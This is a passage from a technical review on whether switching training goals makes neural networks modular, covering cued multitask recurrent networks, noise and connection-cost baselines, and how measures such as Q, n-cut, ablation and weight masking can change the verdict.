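r_t = f(W r_{t−1} + U x_t + b + c_k)

Here x_t is the rest of the input. The cue in effect gives every unit a separate bias for each task.

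On the retina task, for example, a network can switch from AND to OR by raising one bias by 1. A cue for OR with a weight of 1 would do this without retraining. A cued network can thus learn both goals together and keep them in one set of weights, while an uncued network has to readapt through the loss after every switch. The argument that modules help a network readapt quickly is therefore weak for cued networks, because they don't need to readapt.

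Removing the cue doesn't always create a conflict, however. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on 20 cued tasks, in which the network receives directions through two input channels and must respond in the correct direction at the correct time. Some pairs of these tasks would conflict without the cue and others wouldn't:

| One task | Another task | Conflict without a cue? |
|---|---|---|
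| Respond towards a stimulus that is still on | Respond towards a stimulus after it has gone | No |
| Choose the stronger of two stimuli in channel 1, with channel 2 empty | The same with the channels exchanged | No |
| Respond towards the stimulus | Respond away from it | Yes |
| Choose the stronger stimulus in channel 1 and ignore channel 2 | The same with the channels exchanged | Yes |

In the first two pairs, the input shows what to do, so one network without a cue could satisfy both tasks, as a single matrix satisfies both goals in the 2009 linear model. The last two pairs resemble AND and OR on the retina task.

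Even with a cue, some networks got stuck at about 75 per cent accuracy on the last pair because they ignored the cue and combined the two channels. Networks trained jointly without a cue would probably learn to do the same. Combining the channels gives the right answer in the half of trials where both favour the same answer, and about half of the time when they disagree. Yang and colleagues solved this problem by presenting these two tasks five times as often as the others.

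A recurrent network that received feedback, such as the correct answer to the previous trial, could also work out the current goal and keep it in its activity as a cue. A test of MVG in recurrent networks would have to withhold such feedback, or reset the activity between trials, so that the network could adapt only by changing its weights.

### Clusters in a network with 20 tasks

Yang and colleagues' standard network had 256 recurrent units, and each training step used 64 trials of a single task. The tasks came in random order, so the task changed after about 91 per cent of steps. Switching that fast is close to joint training, and the cue removed the conflicts between tasks, though one could call this setup MVG with the shortest possible switching interval.

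To find out what each unit did, Yang and colleagues measured how much its output varied across the stimuli of each task and averaged this variance over time. This gave each unit a profile of 20 variances, one per task. They then used k-means clustering to group units with similar profiles, trying every number of groups from 2 to 30 and keeping the number that separated the groups best.

Yang and colleagues found about 15 clusters in the network they examined most closely. One was used for tasks that required a response away from the stimulus. Two others were used for decisions, one for each input channel. Another was active both when the network compared two simultaneous stimuli and when it compared a stimulus with one it had to remember. They also silenced each cluster in turn to see which tasks the network then performed worse on. They concluded that the clusters corresponded to processes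 that several tasks share, rather than to individual tasks.

This is the kind of functional modularity that MVG is supposed to produce, and good evidence that gradient descent can find shared subgoals without being given them. But it doesn't show that switching helps, because Yang and colleagues didn't compare their training with slower switching or truly simultaneous training. A fixed-goal run would also need a different measure, since each unit in a network trained on one task has only one variance, not a profile that can be clustered.

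The number of clusters depended heavily on the activation function. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings, including four activation functions. ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, both keep rising as the input grows. More than 80 per cent of the networks with these functions had over five clusters. The other two functions were tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, and a version of tanh that outputs zero for negative inputs. About 80 per cent of those networks had two clusters, the lowest number the method could return.

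Yang and colleagues left the reason open. ReLU units may specialise partly because they can output zero during tasks that don't use them. The cut-off version of tanh can also output zero, but it rarely led to many clusters, so its levelling off at high inputs, which ReLU doesn't do, seems to matter too.

There is a complication, because none of the simpler recurrent networks with either version of tanh learned all 20 tasks. The tanh results come from networks with additional gates that control how fast each unit changes. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) provides a useful check with an easier set of 11 cued tasks, also in random order. Both its softplus and its tanh networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on every task. For one pair of tasks, it compared each unit's variances A and B using the fraction

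(A − B) / (A + B)

A unit counted as specialised if this fraction was above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning one variance was more than three times the other. In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of units were specialised, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks. Failure to learn therefore can't explain the whole difference, although scoring units individually can miss cases where a network separates tasks across combinations of units.

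A penalty on the sizes of the weights had much less effect on the number of clusters than the activation function did. This contrasts with Shi, Ouyang and Qian's jointly trained feedforward networks, in which a fairly strong weight penalty greatly increased specialisation. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so they don't contradict each other. An MVG experiment that used only tanh units might find no functional modules because of the activation function rather than the goals.

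### Clusters, wiring and shared dynamics

Yang and colleagues also traced the wiring behind the two tasks in which the network has to ignore one channel. They found one group of units that processed channel 1, a second that processed channel 2, and a third that received input from both and was needed for all the decision tasks. Silencing the first group ruined only the task that relied on channel 1. The cue for the task that relied on channel 2 strongly inhibited this group, so the cue determined which module the network used.

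Units in each of the first two groups excited one another and strongly inhibited units in the other group. If Q is calculated from the absolute sizes of the weights, this inhibition counts as strong wiring between groups and lowers the score. Connections that keep two modules from interfering with each other can therefore make a network look less modular.

*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that recurrent networks trained on tasks with shared parts can form functional clusters, but that units in the same cluster aren't especially strongly connected to each other. It then uses a training method designed to make the wiring modular too. Like a connection cost, this can favour modules even when the goal is fixed.

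A network can even reuse a computation without giving it a separate group of units. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied this kind of reuse. A dynamical motif is a pattern in how the activity of the whole network develops over time. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* describes a version of the task set with 15 cued tasks, whose inputs stay constant within each phase of a trial. Researchers can then look for fixed points, which are patterns of activity r that the network would maintain for as long as the input u stayed the same:

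r = f(W r + U u + b)

A network could remember a direction, for example, by using a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. Two tasks that require memory could use the same ring, even if every unit took part in it. The network would then share a subgoal between tasks, but a search for groups of units might not find any.

The networks of Yang and colleagues could also recombine what they had learned. They had separate cues for responding towards a stimulus, responding away from it, and responding towards it after a delay. The network could respond away from the stimulus after a delay if the experimenters set its cue inputs to

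away + (towards after a delay − towards)

This didn't work for every group of tasks. It failed for a task in which the network had to judge whether two stimuli matched.

Networks that had already trained on tasks with similar components learned a new task substantially faster than networks that had trained on other tasks. They could learn it even when training changed only the weights from the cue inputs, which is the same as finding a new set of biases. This supports MVG's premise that a network with the right parts can adapt through small changes. But the parts came from cued training on a random mixture of tasks, so repeated readaptation was not necessary to create them.

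### Training on one task after another

Yang and colleagues also trained networks on tasks in sequence, with 400,000 trials of each. Ordinary training often made the networks forget earlier tasks. A second group, trained with a penalty for changing weights that had been important for earlier tasks, forgot much less.

Protecting the weights also changed how the units specialized. For the two tasks with a channel to ignore, the networks with protected weights had many units that served both tasks about equally and relatively few that specialized in one. Networks with and without protection trained on the same sequence of tasks, so the order alone doesn't explain the difference. The penalty probably caused it by forcing the networks to reuse old weights for new tasks, even where separate units would have worked better. Networks in which only some of the weights could change had a similar mix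 of units.

These runs don't test switching between the two tasks, because Yang and colleagues still mixed their trials together to avoid favouring one channel. They also made the decisions easier than in the main experiment, and no earlier task returned. The result is a warning that adding protection against forgetting to an MVG experiment can make the network better at keeping its old skills but less modular.

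### When built-in modules specialise

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) examines when a network with modular wiring also divides the work between its modules. The main networks all consist of two simple recurrent modules that run for two to five steps (Béna and Goodman, 2024 preprint, methods). In most experiments the input stays the same throughout, so the extra steps mainly let the modules communicate.

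In the basic version, each module receives one handwritten digit. The network must report one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd.

Béna and Goodman controlled the wiring through p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist. With dense wiring inside the modules,

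Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

To measure functional specialisation, they trained a separate reader to recognise each digit from the activity of each module. A module is specialised if the reader can recover one digit from it much better than the other. Two other measures showed similar trends.

With 25 units per module, specialisation remained weak even above a Q of 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5. This is less surprising given the formula, because a Q of 0.4 corresponds to p = 1/9, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, which is enough to send much more than one bit. At a Q of 0.49, there are still about six connections in each direction.

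Specialisation also depended on the task and on the size of the modules. It was weak when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one digit then tells you a lot about the other. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if each had too few units to recognise both. A large network trained under MVG might therefore remain mixed because it has enough units to do the task without dividing the work, while a smaller one would divide it.

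In further experiments, Béna and Goodman switched the inputs on at random times and found that specialisation changed as information passed between the modules. A recurrent network's functional modularity score therefore depends on when the experimenter measures it.

The goal never changed in any of these experiments. They show when modular wiring leads to modular function, but not how modular wiring could arise. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports a similar difficulty with a fixed memory task that had two independent channels. Its recurrent networks kept mixing the channels until training penalized the information shared by two predefined groups of units. The networks that mixed the channels performed about as well as those that separated them. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, different tasks needed different processes,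 so some units could be useful in one task and idle in another. That may be why clusters formed there without such a penalty, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Switching in blocks without a cue

The closest work on uncued switching is Sandbrink and colleagues' study of gated linear networks. These networks store the current task in gates that scale each weight matrix up or down. They aren't recurrent in the usual sense, because no activity passes from one input to the next.

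In the main simulation, two tasks alternated in blocks of length 1.0. The time constant, roughly the time a quantity needs to adjust, was 1.3 for the weights and 0.03 for the gates, so the gates responded about 43 times faster to the same slope. With these settings, and penalties that kept the gates positive and their total near 1, each matrix specialised in one task.

The penalties don't reward specialisation directly. Two gates at 0.5 satisfy both penalties, and the network can still fit the current task by changing both matrices. Specialisation helps because the network adapts faster after a switch, as in the original argument for MVG, but here through gradient descent on a single network. The gates don't always need a shorter time constant. In tasks with many independent dimensions, each gate changes faster than the weights because it gathers error signals from a whole matrix.

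When Sandbrink and colleagues gave a network four matrices for two tasks, it spread each task over several of them. The network used one matrix per task and shut down the other two only when the researchers added a penalty on the size of the weights.

They also explain why longer blocks help. Early in training, a block of task A makes the two matrices slightly different, and to a first approximation the next block of task B reverses the change. What remains after the two blocks is a smaller effect that grows with the square of the block length τ. In a total training time T there are T/(2τ) such pairs of blocks, so the accumulated difference is proportional to

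(T / 2τ) · τ² = Tτ / 2

Doubling the block length therefore doubles the early growth of specialisation for the same amount of training. This calculation is accurate only for blocks much shorter than the time constant of the gates, and the blocks in the main simulation are not that short. But longer blocks also helped in the simulations, including those of an ordinary two-layer linear network with a fast, regularised second layer.

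When Sandbrink and colleagues made the tasks overlap, specialisation mostly persisted but slowly weakened. That makes sense for modules that each handle a whole task, because similar tasks need less separation. MVG instead requires one module for each shared part.

The tasks in which the network has to ignore one channel would be well suited to combining these two lines of research. An experimenter could remove the cue from Yang and colleagues' network, alternate the two tasks in blocks, and let the biases learn faster than the other weights. The biases could then turn the channel groups on and off, as the cue did before. A cued run with the same blocks would show whether having to readapt matters, and a run with equally fast biases on one task would be the fixed-goal comparison.

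Recent work on task switching in recurrent networks has instead compared architectures. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) trained networks on two tasks in alternating phases, and each switch brought a new level of difficulty for that task. Networks with a built-in division modelled on the brain's cortex and cerebellum adapted faster after each switch than ordinary recurrent networks. Total progress, measured as the area under the learning curve, was 5,644 ± 13 for the divided networks and 3,187 ± 83 for the ordinary ones. Both kinds of network trained on alternating tasks, so the 77 per cent advantage reflects the built-in structure, not an effect of switching on the wiring.

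## Fixed modular tasks as a comparison

A task can divide into parts without ever changing. If a network trained on such a task becomes modular anyway, an experimenter can attribute only the additional modularity in a network trained on changing goals to the switching. How modular a network becomes on a fixed task depends heavily on factors such as noise, dropout and penalties on the weights, which people often add to training for other reasons.

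### Four functions that never change

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, used gradient descent to train a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 32 units. The network has four inputs and four outputs, and each output must be a random curved function of one input:

y₁ = f₁(x₁), y₂ = f₂(x₂), y₃ = f₃(x₃), y₄ = f₄(x₄)

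The functions stay the same throughout. A modular network would have four separate channels, but a network can also mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later.

During training, each hidden unit passes on its activity h plus random noise with an average of zero and a variance of

σ²|h|^α

If α is 0, the noise is additive, meaning its size doesn't depend on the activity. If α is 1, the variance grows in proportion to the activity, roughly as in the firing of some real neurons. If α is 2, the typical size of the noise is a fixed percentage of the activity, 10 per cent in the main runs (σ = 0.1).

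To count the modules in a layer, Qian and colleagues compared the sizes of the units' incoming weights. Let S be the table of similarities between units, where 1 means that two units draw on the inputs in the same proportions and 0 means that they share no inputs. Let D be the diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of S, and I the identity matrix. The test looks at the eigenvalues of

L = I − D⁻¹S

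which are the factors by which L stretches the directions it leaves unchanged. If the 32 units form four groups of eight, and each group draws on a single input, every row of S adds up to 8. L then has four eigenvalues of 0 and 28 of 1. Every network has at least one eigenvalue of 0, so the sign of four modules is a wide gap between the fourth eigenvalue and the fifth.

The gap appeared when α was 1 or 2. Without noise or with additive noise, the connections stayed mixed, although the task was just as modular. A task with separable parts is therefore not enough to make a gradient-trained network modular, but the right kind of noise can make it modular without any change of goal.

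Stronger noise widened the gap but also made the network less accurate. Qian and colleagues measured this trade-off in networks that were small for the task, with five runs at each noise level. They chose a noise level of 0.1 for the main experiment because it roughly balanced the two effects.

The four-function task is easier to split than the retina task because each subgoal has its own output. In a variant closer to the retina task, the second and third targets were mixtures of two functions, (f₂ + f₃)/√2 and (f₃ − f₂)/√2. With a penalty that imitates the noise, the network kept four separate channels up to the last layer of weights and mixed f₂ and f₃ only in that layer. So a fixed goal that combines subgoals can also produce one module for each subgoal.

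### Why the kind of noise matters

In a network with one hidden layer, the noise raises the expected squared error by

ΔL = σ² Σᵢ |hᵢ|^α ‖wᵢ‖²

where ‖wᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared outgoing weights of unit i. With additive noise, the activity drops out and only the squared weights remain, which is an L2 penalty (the penalty behind weight decay). Rotating the hidden layer doesn't change this sum, so mixing costs nothing extra, as in the linear example with the 45-degree rotation. Qian and colleagues infer that L2 penalties won't effectively separate the inputs in any network, and their runs with an explicit L2 penalty did stay mixed.

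A network can also easily reduce the effect of additive noise by making its activities large, whether or not it is modular. If a unit's incoming weights and bias double and its outgoing weights halve, a network of the kind they used still computes the same function. The unit's contribution to ΔL falls to a quarter when α is 0 and to a half when α is 1, but doesn't change when α is 2.

Noise that grows with activity doesn't separate the inputs in every network. With α = 2, a linear network that had to copy four inputs to four outputs stayed densely mixed. As the rotation example shows, if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the units have the same average squared activity before and after the rotation, so ΔL is the same too. The linear network also had no biases and much simpler functions to learn, so this control changed several things at once. Linear networks did separate the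 inputs in one case, with α = 1 and only one non-zero input at a time, where ΔL is about 1.4 times as large for the rotated arrangement as for the modular one.

In a nonlinear network, a unit that mixes inputs has a nonlinear response that depends on all of them, and other units have to cancel the unwanted part. Noise makes the cancellation inexact. Qian and colleagues use this argument to explain why modular networks tolerate noise better, and it probably also explains why training with noise favours them. The type of unit also matters. The main runs used leaky ReLUs, which still separated the inputs when Qian and colleagues replaced the noise with a penalty on squared activity times squared outgoing weight. Tanh and sigmoid units, which level off, separated the inputs less under this penalty.

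Dropout, which switches off random units during training, works like noise with α = 2. If each unit has a 5 per cent chance of being off, the average squared disturbance is 0.05h², five times the 0.01h² of the main runs. Qian and colleagues found that dropout at this rate also separated the connections. Since people often use dropout to prevent overfitting, an experimenter could introduce a cause of modularity without meaning to.

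### Weight penalties are less predictable

Qian and colleagues' argument that L2 penalties don't favour separation holds exactly only for linear hidden units. In a nonlinear network, the mixed and modular solutions usually aren't rotations of each other, and one may need larger weights than the other.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, made the same prediction for the same reason. They trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits with various penalties and dropout rates, kept the 249 that reached at least 80 per cent accuracy, and grouped hidden units that behaved alike. Contrary to their prediction, L2 penalties raised the modularity score. A weight penalty also increased specialisation in Shi and colleagues' networks. These experiments used different tasks and measures from Qian and colleagues', so they don't refute the result on the four functions,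 but weight decay may still affect the results of a switching experiment.

Lange and colleagues had also expected dropout to lower Q, but it raised Q more than any penalty did. They attribute this to redundancy, with dropout making units near-copies of one another so that one can replace another that is off. These copies form tight groups even if the groups don't match any part of the task. A rise in Q from dropout therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network has separated its subgoals.

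### Two digits and one fixed sum

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) provides a fixed-goal baseline for a task much like the two-digit arithmetic. The networks were trained to take two digits side by side and output the last digit of their sum. In the comparison task, the two digits always matched and the correct output was that digit, so either half of the input was enough. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and were trained by gradient descent on one goal throughout.

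Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups and measured how much of each group's connection weight led outside it. To see what the sizes of the weights alone would produce, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and repeated the measurement. Dividing their published scores by 12 gives the average share of weight that leaves a group:

| Task (no dropout or pruning) | Trained network | Shuffled weights | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
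|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 82.3% | 85.9% | 5 of 5 |
| Same digit twice | 83.7% | 84.2% | 2 of 5 |

The sum task produced more grouping than chance, and by a wider margin than the comparison task. When pictures of clothing replaced the digits, the margin over shuffled weights was again larger for the sum task, but networks that only had to recognise one class had slightly less weight between groups. The effect is small, since more than four fifths of the weight is still between groups. Filan and colleagues don't show that the groups correspond to the left and right digits.

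Any kind of learning may produce some of this grouping. Filan and colleagues trained networks to memorise random labels for 3,000 images of random pixels. Those trained without dropout were about as clusterable as ordinary digit networks. Networks that couldn't learn their random labels were no more clusterable than untrained ones until pruning removed most of their weights. This is another reason to compare only networks that have learned their tasks equally well.

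### Connection costs in evolved networks

The 2013 retina experiments are the evolutionary counterpart. Unlike the gradient studies, they include runs with and without switching, each with and without a connection cost. Clune and colleagues plotted the scores for switching instead of listing them, so the second row of this table is approximate.

| Goal | Q without a connection cost | Q with a connection cost |
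|---|---|---|
| Fixed at "L and R" | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Switching between "and" and "or" | Similar to 0.42 at the best switching rates, lower when goals change slowly | Above 0.42 |

Switching raised modularity in both columns, so the cost doesn't explain the whole effect in these evolved networks. But someone who compared only the fixed goal without a cost and the switching goals with a cost would have attributed the entire difference to switching, even though the cost alone can produce more than half of it.

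Clune and colleagues ran controls to show that the cost itself was responsible. Selecting networks for a random number in addition to performance did not have the same effect, and neither did making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. Costs based on the number of connections worked about as well as costs based on their length.

The connection cost also raised Q when the task was to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which doesn't divide into left and right subproblems. The increase was smaller than on the retina task, but it means a higher Q under a connection cost is not by itself evidence of subgoals. Better evidence is that 39 per cent of the retina runs with a connection cost, and none of those without, contained one unit that answered the left subproblem perfectly and another that did so for the right.

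### Connection costs in reinforcement learning

Gradient-trained networks respond to connection costs in a similar way. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained agents by reinforcement learning to move around small grids. In one task, the agent had to reach a specified key out of two. In the other two tasks, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, on a flat grid in one and a three-dimensional grid in the other. Positions varied between episodes, but the network received them as inputs, so each task stayed the same.

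The network that chose the actions had two hidden layers of 32 units, and each unit had a position on a plane. A connection with weight w and length d cost

λ log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1)

where λ sets the strength of the cost. Lengths ran from 1 to about 1.41, so for small weights the longest connections cost about nine times as much as the shortest. During training, the program also swapped the positions of units within a layer whenever this reduced the total cost.

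As λ rose, the networks split into modules that each controlled movement along one axis. The split appeared first in the later layers, while the modules still shared inputs. Soligo and colleagues checked the modules' functions by disabling them one at a time. In one network, disabling a module reduced upward and downward moves by 95 per cent.

By the time the modules first emerged, the success rate had fallen by 11.4 per cent in the flat obstacle task and 12.5 per cent in the three-dimensional one, but by only 0.8 per cent in the key task. At higher costs, the modules in the obstacle tasks became completely independent, and the networks relied more on information about the goal and less on information about the obstacles. When Soligo and colleagues raised the cost further, the networks used only information about the goal. Beyond some threshold, the success rate collapsed and the wiring was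 no longer sparse.

The most modular networks could probably separate completely because they neglected the obstacles, which were part of the task. Whether a step to the right hits an obstacle depends on the obstacle's vertical position as well as its horizontal one, so two modules that share no information can't reliably avoid it. In the key task, by contrast, both modules kept using the input that identified the correct key because both needed it.

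### Matching the controls

A switching run that includes noise, dropout or a connection cost needs a fixed-goal run with the same addition for comparison. Otherwise the addition, rather than the switching, may account for the difference between the runs, as weight shrinkage did for most of the rise in Q in the CIFAR-10 runs.

Using the same penalty strength in both runs may not make the comparison fair, because the error jumps after every change of goal and the penalty then counts for less, relative to the error, in the switching run. An experimenter could train both kinds of network at several penalty strengths and compare the modularity of those that reach the same accuracy. This would also help identify networks that look modular only because they have stopped doing part of the task. Both runs should also use the same number of distinct examples, because Qian and colleagues found that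 a network trained on too few examples stays mixed even under a penalty that favours modules.

A strong addition such as noise can also hide an effect of switching. If noise already separates a fixed-goal network into four clean channels, switching can't separate them further. The most informative comparisons are those where the fixed goal leaves the network mixed, such as the four-function task without noise.

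That task would be easy to turn into a test of MVG. The second and third targets could alternate between the pair f₂ and f₃ and the pair of mixtures (f₂ + f₃)/√2 and (f₃ − f₂)/√2, with no input to mark the current goal. The subgoals would stay the same and only their combination would change. Joint training would be a usable control, because the average of the two goals is another mixture of the same kind, with f₂ and f₃ rotated by 22.5 degrees and shrunk to 92 per cent. As in the two-digit task, a mixed network could adapt to each switch by changing only its output weights, so there is no strong reason to expect modules. But if the switching network separated its inputs and the fixed-goal and joint-training networks did not, noise and connection costs could not explain the difference.

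## How the choice of modularity measure changes the verdict

An experimenter has to choose a measure of separation to tell whether switching goals made a network separate its subgoals. The choice can decide the result, because the same network can look modular on one measure and mixed on another. The score Q can change even when the network computes the same thing as before and every unit does the same job.

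### Q depends on the scale of the units

One example is a network with two channels, each containing one input, one hidden ReLU unit and one output. In both layers, connections within a channel have weight 1 and connections across channels have weight 0.2. The weights add up to 4.8, of which 4 lie within channels. Each channel has half of the connection ends, so grouping the units by channel gives Q = 4/4.8 − 1/2 = 0.333.

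Multiplying the first hidden unit's incoming weights (and its bias, if it has one) by 10 and its outgoing weights by 0.1 leaves the network's output the same for every input, because the two changes cancel. Rotating the hidden layer of a linear network also preserved the output, but it changed what each unit responded to. After this rescaling, each unit still responds to the same things in the same proportions.

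| Grouping by channel | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 4.8 | 14.52 |
| Share of weight inside the channels | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Share of connection ends in the first channel | 0.500 | 0.779 |
| Share of weight inside expected by chance | 0.500 | 0.656 |
| Q | 0.333 | 0.178 |

The share of weight inside the channels stays the same. Q falls because the first channel now holds most of the connection weight, so random wiring would put more weight inside it. With a factor of 100 instead of 10, Q falls to 0.013.

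Searching for the best grouping doesn't solve the problem. After the rescaling by 10, the highest possible Q is 0.196, and the grouping that reaches it puts the first output in the second channel. The first output still depends mostly on the first hidden unit, but the weight between them is now only 0.1, while the weight from the other hidden unit is 0.2.

One remedy is to bring all hidden units to the same scale before calculating the score. Filan and colleagues did this in experiments that rewarded networks for being easy to divide, because training could otherwise have improved the score by rescaling alone. After every training step, they scaled each hidden unit so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias summed to 2. This would make the two versions of the six-unit network identical, with a Q of 0.333. Their ordinary measurements, as they define them, don't include this step.

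Differences in scale can easily arise in training. Without weight decay, gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference between the sums of a ReLU unit's squared incoming and squared outgoing weights constant, so any initial imbalance remains. Weight decay reduces the imbalance, and large steps can change it. Two networks trained with different weight decay or learning rates can therefore have different Q scores even if their units split the computation in the same way.

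### Spectral clustering and the choice of baseline

Filan and colleagues use another weight-based score. They treat the network as a graph in which the strength of each link is the absolute size of the weight. If A is the table of link strengths and D is the diagonal matrix of each unit's total, they calculate the eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹A, the same construction that Qian and colleagues used to count modules. The k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give every unit k coordinates, and strongly linked units tend to get similar ones. K-means clustering then sorts the units into k groups. The score for these groups is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

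n-cut = Σ_s c_s / d_s

Here c_s is the weight of the connections that leave group s, and d_s is the weight of all connection ends in the group, as in the formula for Q. A lower n-cut means the network is easier to divide. For the six-unit network grouped by channel, n-cut rises from 0.33 to 0.48 after the rescaling, so this measure has the same weakness as Q.

Like Q, the score needs a baseline. Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with both untrained networks and shuffled copies of the trained ones. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions, as they did for fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. Untrained networks of the same shape had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4.

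| Training (no pruning) | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or dropout | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |

An L1 penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the absolute sizes of the weights. Networks trained with this penalty are the most modular of the four kinds when compared with untrained networks, but the least modular when compared with networks whose weights have been shuffled, where they score below chance. This is probably because the penalty leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones. Shuffling scatters the large weights, which leaves some small sets of units almost disconnected from the rest and easy to cut off.

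The verdict also depends on the number of groups into which the network is divided. Filan and colleagues clustered 40 pruned networks, trained on digits or pictures of clothing, and compared each with 320 shuffles. None of the networks was more modular than all its shuffles with two groups, but 37 were with four groups and all 40 were with seven. Two groups would be the natural choice for the retina task or a pair of digits, and might work better there, because a single digit or item of clothing has no two obvious halves.

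A network can have a lower n-cut than every one of its shuffles and still differ from them only slightly. ResNet-50, a large image classifier, had an n-cut of 4.125, compared with 4.185 ± 0.001 for its shuffles. On average, 34.4 per cent of a group's connection weight led outside the group, compared with 34.9 per cent in the shuffles.

Strong grouping also doesn't mean that the groups match parts of the task. In another experiment, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden unit one of ten tags at random. Before training, they multiplied the weights between units with different tags by 0.6 and strengthened the weights between units with the same tag. After ordinary training on digits, the networks were as accurate as usual and had an average n-cut of 8.72, far below the average of 10.07 when their weights were shuffled. Since the tags were random, the task can't have determined which units started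 out strongly connected.

### Grouping units by their causes or their effects

Lange and colleagues compared units by what they do. They gave every pair of units in a hidden layer a similarity score, then searched for the grouping with the highest Q, using these scores in place of connection weights.

Two of the measures are upstream, meaning they depend on what drives the units. One is the absolute covariance of the two units' outputs across the pictures. The other compares how the units respond to small changes in each pixel. The two downstream measures depend on what the units affect. One compares how a small change in each unit changes the network's outputs. The other is the second derivative of the loss with respect to both units, which measures how much the effect of one unit on the loss depends on the other unit.

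Lange and colleagues also used a normalised version of each measure. If S_ij is the similarity of units i and j, the normalised score is

S_ij / √(S_ii S_jj)

which lies between 0 and 1. This removes the rescaling problem. If one unit's output becomes ten times as large, its covariance with another unit and the square root in the denominator both grow by a factor of ten.

The two families can disagree. Suppose a network reads two digits, x and y, and has to output x + y and x² + y². Its four hidden units hold x, x², y and y². Upstream measures group x with x² because both depend on the left digit, and y with y² because both depend on the right one. Downstream measures group x with y because both affect only the first output, and x² with y² because both affect only the second. Each grouping has a Q of 0.5 on its own normalised measure and −0.5 on the other. Both groupings are correct, but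 only the upstream one matches the subgoals of reading the left and right digits.

In Lange and colleagues' trained networks, the upstream measures mostly grouped units similarly to one another, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. The same was true in wider and deeper networks, and when they calculated the Q of one measure's grouping on another measure's similarities.

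Training slightly increased the agreement between the upstream and downstream measures. But much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so two measures can agree on a grouping even when training has produced no modules. All the networks learned to classify single digits, and Lange and colleagues think upstream and downstream groups might match better on more structured tasks.

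The retina task is structured, but its single output makes downstream measures uninformative in the last hidden layer. Every unit in that layer affects the same output sum, so any two units with non-zero outgoing weights have a normalised downstream similarity of exactly 1, and no division into groups has a Q above 0. A network with several units for the left object and several for the right could be perfectly divided upstream and still score 0 downstream. Downstream measures can be informative in earlier layers because a unit's effect on the output there varies from picture to picture.

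### Removing units and masking weights

A more direct test is to disable part of the network and see what it can no longer do. In the six-unit network with positive inputs, removing the first hidden unit reduces the first output's response to the first input from 1.04 to 0.04, but reduces the second output's response to the second input only from 1.04 to 1.00. Rescaling the unit does not change the result.

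Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the test to groups of units they had found by clustering image classifiers. They split each group by layer, set all weights into and out of one part to zero, and recorded the drop in accuracy. For comparison, they removed 19 random sets of the same number of units from the same layer.

The clustered groups were unusually important more often than chance would predict, but the average group was not always more important than a random one. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and clustered by their weights, removing a typical group did less damage than removing a random set. In these networks, clustering therefore finds important groups if one counts the exceptional ones, but not if one looks at the average.

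Hod and colleagues also tested whether each group handled particular classes, in which case removing it should damage performance on some classes much more than others. The damage was almost never more uneven than when they removed random sets. But when they generated an image to activate a whole group as strongly as possible, the groups usually responded more strongly than random sets did. They concluded that the groups process related features of the input, but not particular classes.

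Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started instead with a subtask and searched for the weights it needs. They froze a trained network and gave each weight an initial probability of 0.9 of being kept. They then trained these probabilities on one subtask, with a penalty that favoured removing weights. This produced a mask that either keeps or removes each weight. Keeping only the selected weights tests whether they are sufficient for the subtask. Keeping only the other weights tests whether the network can still do the subtask without the selected ones.

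In one experiment, a feedforward network learned to calculate two sums, a + b and c + d, each modulo 100. The sums had separate inputs and outputs, and the network received one pair of numbers at a time.

| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those selected for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All the others | 20% | 94% |

Guessing would give 1 per cent, so the network had used nearly separate sets of weights for the two sums, although the task never changed. This is a success by the standard of the retina experiments, but Csordás and colleagues regard it as a failure because the network learned addition twice instead of reusing one adder. Each sum also had its own inputs and outputs, which made separation easy. When addition and multiplication shared their inputs and outputs, the network shared more weights in its first and last layers than in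 the layers between them.

Csordás and colleagues trained masks on convolutional image classifiers and found sets of weights whose removal greatly reduced accuracy on a single class. A trained mask can pick out a class's weights wherever they are in the network. Their finding seems to contradict Hod and colleagues' result, but Hod and colleagues first grouped whole units and then looked for effects on classes.

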